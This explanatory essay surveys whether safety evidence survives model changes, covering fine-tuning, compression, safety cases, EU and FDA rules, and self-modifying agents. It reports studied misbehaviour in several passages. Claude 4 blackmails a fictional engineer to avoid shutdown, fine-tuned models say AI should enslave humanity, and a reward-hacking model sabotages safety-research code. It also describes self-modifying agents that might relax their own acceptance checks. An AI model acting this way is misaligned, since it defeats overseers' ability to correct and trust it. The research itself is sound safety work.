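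Their certificate gives a range for every unit in the network. Anyone can check it one layer at a time by confirming that values within one layer's ranges always lead to values within the next layer's ranges, and that the last ranges imply the property. For one ACAS Xu network, the property was that the first of five possible pieces of advice never gets the highest score. According to the certificate, its score is at most 1.7532 and the third's is at least 2.0411, so the first is always lower by at least 0.2879. By the margin rule, this property would survive any change that moved each score by less than about 0.14.

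To allow larger changes, the method adds three steps to retraining:

1. It generates a few extra training examples from the inputs that each certificate covers, and labels them with the old network's answers.
2. During training, it penalises changes that take the network outside the certified ranges.
3. If a range no longer holds, it tries to loosen that range without spoiling the rest of the proof. If this fails, it adjusts the weights.

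The first two steps make the property more likely to survive, but only the third restores a broken proof. Pham and Sun report that every model they trained on four datasets kept all its verified properties, whereas ordinary continual learning often lost some. Their models also often remained accurate on their tasks. However, the networks were small, and one example has only ten units in each hidden layer. No comparable proof covers the retraining of a large language model.

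In that example, a network that recognises the digits 0 and 1 learns to recognise 2 and 3. The researchers add new units that can use the old units' outputs but can't influence them, so the old part of the network can keep its certified ranges while the new part learns. Those ranges show only that an image of a 1 scores higher for 1 than for 0. That proof can remain valid, but someone still has to prove that the image scores higher for 1 than for 2 or 3, because the network can now give those answers too.

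### When sharing proofs doesn't help

A verifier can also reuse work across proofs when the network stays the same and the question changes. For example, an owner may want to know whether changing any three pixels could alter a network's answer. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 80 million sets of three. Even after grouping many of these sets together, the verifier may have tens of thousands of similar questions to answer.

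*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to save time by using templates. A template is a set of ranges at some middle layer, together with a proof that all values within them lead to the right answer. For each new question, the verifier calculates ranges up to that layer. If they fit inside the template, it can stop, because the rest of the proof already exists. In the paper's tests, up to 95 percent of questions matched a template.

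In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues tested networks trained in several different ways and found that this success depends heavily on the network. In one set of tests, the existing method was up to 1.91 times as fast as ordinary verification where templates worked. Where they didn't, speed fell by up to 14 percent because the verifier spent time on comparisons that almost never succeeded.

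Das and colleagues attribute the failures to units that could be either on or off within the calculated ranges, which make the bounds less precise. A template that covers many questions has to allow for every unit that is uncertain in any of them, so if the uncertain units differ between questions, the template may be too imprecise to prove anything. Networks trained with verification in mind usually had fewer of these units, and their templates matched more often.

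Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions for each image, then selects which layers should have templates, if any. For one digit classifier, the existing method matched only 0.5 percent of questions and slowed verification. FastCert selected other layers, matched 88.7 percent and made verification 1.17 times as fast as using no templates. On an ordinarily trained image classifier, neither method found any matches, but FastCert stopped checking for them and lost only about 1 percent of its speed. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

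These experiments reused proofs between questions about the same network. A template's proof concerns only the layers after it, so the template remains valid if developers change the weights only in earlier layers. The verifier then only has to check whether the new ranges fit inside the template. If developers fine-tune the last layer, as they often do when adapting a network to a new task, every template before that layer needs a new proof.

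## Do safety tests still hold after a language model is modified?

Nobody has proved that a large language model refuses dangerous requests or gives honest advice. Developers test their models and have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases for AI as an aspiration, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes it hard to write arguments as rigorous as those in other industries.

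A test result is evidence about one version of a model and one kind of input. If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests picked at random from a large collection, its owner can be 95 percent confident that it would answer fewer than 1 percent of the whole collection harmfully. The result doesn't cover other kinds of requests, or the same requests after someone changes the model.

A safety case combines test results with other reasons for confidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. A modification may undermine one of these reasons and leave the others intact. Compression rarely gives a model new abilities, so the argument that it is unable to cause a catastrophe will usually still hold. Connecting the model to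 a company's email could undermine that argument without changing the model's weights.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small dataset for a particular job. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when customers fine-tune a model without bad intentions. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5.

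The researchers then trained two models for one pass through ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful responses, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to discuss images.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
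| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. With a different system prompt, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 1.8 percent. Changing the system prompt could therefore triple the rate before any fine-tuning.

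Both models became especially willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a test that left out these categories would have understated the change. Mixing examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after fine-tuning was 21.8 percent with 250 such examples, 19.7 percent with 500 and 22.1 percent with 1,000.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost some of their safety training, or that training them to be helpful conflicted with training them to refuse. Both models are now obsolete, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that checking a dataset for harmful content is not enough to predict whether a model trained on it will still pass its old safety test.

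### Narrow training with broad effects

A repeated test can also miss a change because the new behaviour is of a kind the test doesn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They asked the fine-tuned model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

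The researchers repeated the training with the same code, but this time the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class. The model hardly changed. The broad effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. In the first version, the assistant was harming users without telling them.

The misaligned model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only a refusal test like the one Qi and colleagues used would have missed most of the problem.

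Later work found the same effect with other data and much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Repair may therefore need little data once somebody notices the problem.

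These datasets consisted largely of bad examples, and an ordinary company's data would usually contain far fewer. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to normal development. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks the company used. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code for safety research. Further safety training with ordinary chats made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when using tools.

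In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. This might show developers where to look first for changes in behaviour. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

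The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. A dataset that was safe for one model may therefore have a different effect on another, so nobody can certify a fine-tuning dataset once for all models.

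### What compression does

Compression changes a model without teaching it anything new. The most common method is rounding the weights, called quantization. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applied five compression methods to three language models and tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, privacy and resistance to misleading prompts. Models with 4-bit weights remained about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate rounding improved some scores. Rounding the weights to 3 bits or pruning half of them seriously reduced trustworthiness. Ordinary performance tests did not reliably reveal these losses.

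A model's total score on a safety test can stay the same after modification even though individual answers change. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and its compressed version also refuses 950. The compressed version may answer 40 requests that the original refused and refuse 40 that it answered. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes flips, and found them in compressed models whose overall accuracy had barely changed. If some requests matter much more than others, the model's owner needs to compare the two versions' answers one by one.

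Compression can also undo the safety measure called unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private or copyrighted text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but this rose to 83 percent after quantization to 4 bits.

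This happens because these methods change the weights very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and quantization rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3, which erases the change that unlearning made. There is no margin proof for a large language model, so developers have to test the compressed version that people will use.

### Can safety training carry over to new situations?

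A change of setting can change a model's behavior even if its weights stay the same. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. This had worked for models used mostly for chat. But in tests where Claude 4 could act through tools, it sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the system prompt gave the AI another name.

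They first tried to fix this by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations like those in the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three kinds of fictional dilemma, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more data it fell to about 1 percent.

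However, training on situations like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits. The test became less informative because a model could pass it without being much better aligned elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

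A quite different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude gave advice, worked better. With only 3 million tokens, it matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on the audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without this step the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

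Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to work against the earlier training. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of training reinforce each other, but not that the improvement would survive if a customer fine-tuned the model on something unrelated, such as sales emails.

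Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced a similar finding by OpenAI. They rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness, and it improved in areas they hadn't trained it on. It also held up better when prompts told it to adopt a bad character. But the same method gave much weaker results on other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

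Lindsey, at Anthropic, is less optimistic in the more recent *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where some methods carried over and others did not. Nobody fully understands why, so a developer who reuses a method that worked still has to test the new model in situations unlike its training.

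### When do developers assess a model again?

Retesting everything after every change would be slow, so developers set triggers for retesting. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. These triggers were designed to catch gains in dangerous capabilities. The fine-tuning runs that changed behaviour in the experiments above would not have set off either one.

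OpenAI also reviews a model when its use changes, even if its weights stay the same. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the main protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model runs. A review before the model leaves the sandbox makes sense because the sandbox can't offer protection after that. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors its behaviour closely. Public release requires further protection against misuse and large-scale misalignment.

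Models also keep changing after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, to internal ones. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its risk reports at least every six months and revises them if further training changes a model's capabilities or connecting the model to other software raises the risk.

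A safety case can also state in advance which later models it covers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe. According to the independent evaluator METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Such an assessment can still apply after an upgrade, but someone has to check that the new model is within the scope and that the reasons for the conclusion still hold.

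Anthropic wrote a separate report for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report and promised an updated review if the public version changed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

In October 2026, METR published its review of a later report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

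The conclusion therefore depends largely on the model's dangerous capabilities being limited, which is the part of the safety case that progress is most likely to invalidate. Fine-tuning a model to write friendlier emails would probably leave those capabilities as limited as before. A much more capable successor could exceed those limits, and the safety case would then have to rely far more on evidence about alignment.

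Evidence from monitoring can also weaken between versions. Lindsey notes that OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning as less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety case that relied on reading the older model's reasoning would need revision before it could cover the newer one, even if both models passed the same behavioural tests.

### When does the law require a new assessment?

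The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for modified AI systems and modified general-purpose models. The rule for systems applies to high-risk ones, such as many medical devices, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale and a new one after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either alters the purpose for which the system was assessed or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

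The Act also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider specified those changes at the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

The rule for general-purpose models determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties, such as documentation. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for the modification's compute at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know that figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.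 A company above the threshold has duties only for its modification, so it doesn't have to document the original model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical software get future changes approved in advance. Congress authorised this in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The plan describes the planned changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the product keeps its intended use. Any other change requires a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

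### One small fine-tune under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that marks each message from patients recovering from surgery as "urgent" or "routine". It built the software on another developer's language model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company now wants to fine-tune the model on 3 million tokens of messages from two new hospitals.

Each training token takes about the same amount of computing for a given model, so the threshold in the EU's compute rule works out to roughly 5 trillion tokens. The fine-tune would have to be more than 1.6 million times as large to reach it, so the company does not become the provider of a general-purpose model under that rule.

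This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure whether behaviour has changed. Training GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples that made it misaligned would also have fallen far below the threshold. The threshold is meant to decide who has a model provider's duties, which makes this less of a defect. The EU's rule for high-risk systems covers the effects of the change.

Suppose the software is high-risk and its conformity assessment was based on its catching at least 95 percent of urgent messages. The assessment did not cover retraining. If the fine-tuned version catches only 89 percent, the change affects compliance with the accuracy requirement, so it is substantial and the company needs a new assessment. If it catches 97 percent, and the other requirements and the purpose are unaffected, the change is not substantial. The company has to test the new version to find out whether it needs a new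 assessment.

In the United States, the company could have included retraining on new hospitals' messages in its plan. Suppose the FDA-authorised plan requires a new version to catch at least 95 percent of urgent messages overall and 92 percent in every age group when tested on messages kept out of training. The fine-tuned version catches 96 percent overall but only 88 percent of those from patients over 80, so the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company improves the training data and the next version meets both requirements on fresh messages, it can release that version without asking the FDA again.

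Suppose the company also wants the software to write replies to patients. The plan doesn't cover this, so the company would probably need a new FDA submission. In the EU, the new function would probably change the intended purpose, which would make the modification substantial no matter how accurate the software is.

A plan agreed in advance has an advantage over a judgement made afterwards because the company cannot choose an easier test once it has seen the results. The EU's exemption for planned changes can offer a similar advantage if the original assessment includes equally specific tests. Both approaches work best when people know what the product is supposed to do and can list the ways it might fail. The message software can output only two words, so even a badly misaligned version could do harm only by choosing the wrong one. A general assistant can write almost anything and may control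 other software, so its developers can't write a test in advance for every behaviour a fine-tune might change.

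## Can a system certify its own modified successor?

An AI system that rewrites itself has to decide whether to accept the new version before any regulator or developer has assessed it. Tests would cover only some situations, and the old version may be unable to take back control once it has handed it over. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), examines whether such a system could prove in advance that its successor will behave well. "Tiling" agents can approve successors like themselves, which can approve further successors, much as identical tiles can cover a floor.

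### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is that the town below never floods. It takes an action only if it has proved, in a theory T, that the action achieves the goal. It is now considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule with a theory S. Give every possible action a code number b, and let "b is safe" mean that if the successor takes action b, the town doesn't flood. The parent could reason as follows:

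1. The successor takes action b only if S proves that b is safe.
2. If S proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It must also prove that the town is safe if the successor does nothing, because the successor may find no proofs.

The second line requires the soundness schema for S. The parent needs this line for every b because it can't predict which actions the successor will choose. If it could work out each choice in advance, it would have little use for a faster successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the term "Vingean principle" for the requirement that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

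The Löbian obstacle arises when the successor uses the parent's own theory, so that S is T. By Löb's theorem, T proves the second line for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe, so the parent would have to do all of the successor's work beforehand. The parent can't assume the line as an axiom either, because a theory that included it for its own proofs would prove every action safe, including opening all the gates during a storm.

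The obstacle applies only to proofs that the parent hasn't checked. If the successor submits each proof to the parent before acting, the parent can check it like any other proof. But then the parent has to keep control over the successor's actions, and the successor can act only as fast as the parent can check its proofs.

### Trust that runs out

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, in a form that covers statements about any number:

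for every n, if T proves A(n), then A(n).

T+2 adds the same schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent that uses T can't approve another that uses T.

Successive agents also lose mathematical ability. If T is Peano arithmetic (PA), then T+1 proves Goodstein's theorem, which says that every Goodstein sequence ends and which PA cannot prove. PA can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, and it can also prove that it can do this for every number. The new schema lets T+1 derive the theorem from that fact. An agent using T+1 could therefore rely on a program that finishes only because every Goodstein sequence ends, while its successor could not prove that the program always finishes.

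Starting at an infinite level doesn't help much. T+ω contains the axioms of every finite level, so it can prove each of those levels sound. It can't prove its own soundness, so an agent at T+ω has to choose a finite level for its successor. That level can be as high as the agent likes, even one billion, but each later successor must use a lower one. An agent at T+ω+1 can approve a successor at T+ω, but that successor must then choose a finite level for its own successor. Logicians can add levels indexed by larger infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

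A billion handovers would be enough for most purposes, and the loss from one very high level to the next might never matter in practice. The result is more troubling because it suggests that something is wrong with the model. People expect to reason about as well tomorrow as they do today, and they don't have to give up an axiom to justify that expectation.

### Two ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to avoid the descent. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which extends PA and includes the soundness schema for the next. Every agent could then approve its successor, and no theory would directly assert its own soundness. But in this simple form, the theories are inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns any T₀ proof into a T₁ proof, and T₀ can prove this. Since T₀ also includes the schema for T₁, it proves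 itself sound, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

In the repaired version, Tₙ can use the schema for the next theory only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). PA can check this for any particular n, so each agent can still approve the next. But to raise the indices in every possible proof, T₀ would need the condition for all n at once. That amounts to proving ZF consistent, which T₀ can't do.

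The repair also lets T₀ prove that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is in fact consistent, T₀ is consistent but not sound, like PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, so its proofs that a program eventually finishes are unreliable.

The second method adds a symbol, κ, for a whole number that the theory barely constrains. If κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement, the agent may conclude the same statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose each agent must prove that the dam will be safe for the next κ days. The successor takes over tomorrow and will act only on a proof that the dam is safe for κ days from then. The parent can conclude only that the dam is safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow, but including today makes κ days. The successor can use the same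 argument for its own successor. From outside the theory, we can show that κ could be any number, so the dam is safe for any number of days.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that in both constructions every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present either as a realistic design. It would be hard to trust an agent that proves a falsehood about set theory to run a dam, and it is unclear what κ would represent in an agent's model of the world.

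### Does trust have to be a theorem?

Some critics deny that there is an obstacle. They argue that soundness concerns how a logic relates to the world, so a belief in soundness belongs outside the logic. A chess program's code, for example, contains no statement that its rules are the real rules of chess. No reasoner can prove that its own conclusions are true, but people still act on theirs. An agent that acts on its own PA proofs already relies on a belief that PA is sound, so on this view it can rely on a successor's PA proofs too.

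This is convincing for proofs the agent already has. But building a successor means relying on proofs that nobody has found yet, and the critics have to explain how the agent's belief that PA is sound enters that decision. If the agent may use the belief when it decides what to build, it is in effect acting on T+1. A successor that decides in the same way also acts on T+1, which the belief doesn't cover. If the successor may act only on PA proofs, it is weaker than its parent, as in the tower.

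Engineers could instead make the decision themselves by building an agent that accepts any successor with the same axioms, proof checker and rule for accepting successors. If every generation acts only on PA proofs, ZF's proof that PA is sound covers the mathematics of all of them. Someone with a stronger theory can therefore certify the line of successors, even though Löb's theorem prevents the agent from doing so. However, no generation can adopt a new axiom, even a useful one.

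Weaver suggests another restriction, letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is true but who don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in this logic. The approach may suit human-like agents with imperfect information, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on PA proofs, because Löb's theorem holds for provability in PA whatever logic describes the agent's beliefs.

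### Agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that maximises expected value only has to expect its successor's actions to be at least as good as the alternatives, rather than prove that they are good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removed an obstacle but didn't show that such agents tile, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls probabilistic methods only a partial workaround.

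Demski and colleagues sketch some positive results. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other even if it could. The two can be the same agent at different times.

Ordinary decision rules can fail this test. In one example, someone who can predict an agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they give it $100, but only if they predict that it would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads will refuse, because paying then only loses $10. But before the flip, a policy of paying gains $45 on average, so the same agent would want to modify itself into one that pays.

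Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. In their first theorem, Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The theorem assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. For every policy with self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and fairness makes the two equally good. But the agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later.

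UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is less than one third, red looks better, and it may end up with $5. It would then have a reason to force itself to press green.

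The second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. Besides fairness, it assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too, because it comes close to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions.

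Their third theorem replaces both assumptions with five others:

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a choice is worth exactly as much as making that choice anyway while only appearing to self-modify.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects that leaving the other choice to its own calculation of the best combination will turn out at least as well as the best combination it can name now.
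- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the other choice that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.

The proof compares forcing a choice with not forcing it. Fairness implies that forcing the choice is no better than the best combination of the two actions. The third and fourth assumptions imply that this combination is no better than acting well now and letting UDT 1.0 make the other choice. The fifth implies that UDT 1.0 will make that choice anyway, so the agent gains nothing by forcing it. The proof respects the Vingean principle because the agent doesn't need to know what the choice will be.

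However, the third assumption requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent also has to reason about its own probabilities, and the existing framework for doing so consistently is computationally infeasible. The limit on self-modification excludes most changes a real system might make, such as retraining all its weights. The researchers conjecture that methods for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements could lead to a more realistic theorem, but they haven't proved one.

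Even a realistic version would not certify soundness. An agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may be indifferent to some modifications, so it could still remove a safeguard it considers worthless. Tiling also preserves any harmful goals the agent has.

### A proof for every rewrite

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its original code and what counts as useful. A proof searcher systematically tries programs that write proofs. Since the searcher is part of the code, the machine can replace it too. But if the new searcher uses the same axioms, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle to a general proof that all the machine's future rewrites will be useful.

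Requiring proofs also means missing good changes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. For any automatic gate that always reaches a decision, someone can write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the current program scores 0, the gate has either accepted a replacement that is no better or rejected one that is.

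A gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a false one if its proof system is sound, but it must sometimes reject a real one. To prove an improvement, it has to prove that the current program will never output 1, and no sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements.

In practice, the difficulty begins much earlier, with changes such as giving a coding agent a new search tool. Nobody can prove whether the tool will help the agent or confuse it, which may depend on the agent's language model.

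### Tests instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with programming tests. The system started with one coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

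SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software. After 80 rounds on it, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks. It had gained better editing tools, and it made several attempts and chose among them. The table also gives results for Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, and for agents moved to a different model or test.

| Agent and test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
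|---|---|---|
| Developed and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Same, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Same, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed and tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains on unfamiliar models and tests are good evidence that the agents became better at programming in general. Some of the improvement on the original tests may still have been luck. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during development but 30.7 percent on the full test, while the starting agent's score hardly changed between the two. Choosing the highest scorer from many candidates tends to produce this kind of drop.

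Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected them, and a version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse. The archive therefore helps the system find better agents, but membership in it doesn't certify that an agent is better than its parent.

The tests also cover only programming. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modification could worsen misalignment with each generation if the benchmark leaves out safety or robustness. They ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, recorded every change, and found no harmful behaviour. They call benchmark gains necessary but insufficient. The method also assumes that an agent better at these tasks is better at improving itself, which is plausible because rewriting its code is a programming task.

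A test can mislead even if it covers exactly the right tasks. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that pass a time-limited test, although each makes the program worse. In an example with ten tasks, the first program solves them all, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Testing occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

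*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard of evidence weaker than proof but stricter than ordinary testing. The system tests each proposed change separately from the search that produced it, and limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. For example, if it plans to test 20 changes and allows each useless one a 0.25 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that any useless change passes is at most 5 percent. This limits lucky passes, but the certificate covers only the stated objective. If the objective were the score on Moser and colleagues' time-limited test, all five harmful updates could pass.

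The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change how the system selected parents or maintained the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that a revised procedure may relax the criteria for accepting changes, so someone has to recheck any guarantee that depended on the old procedure.
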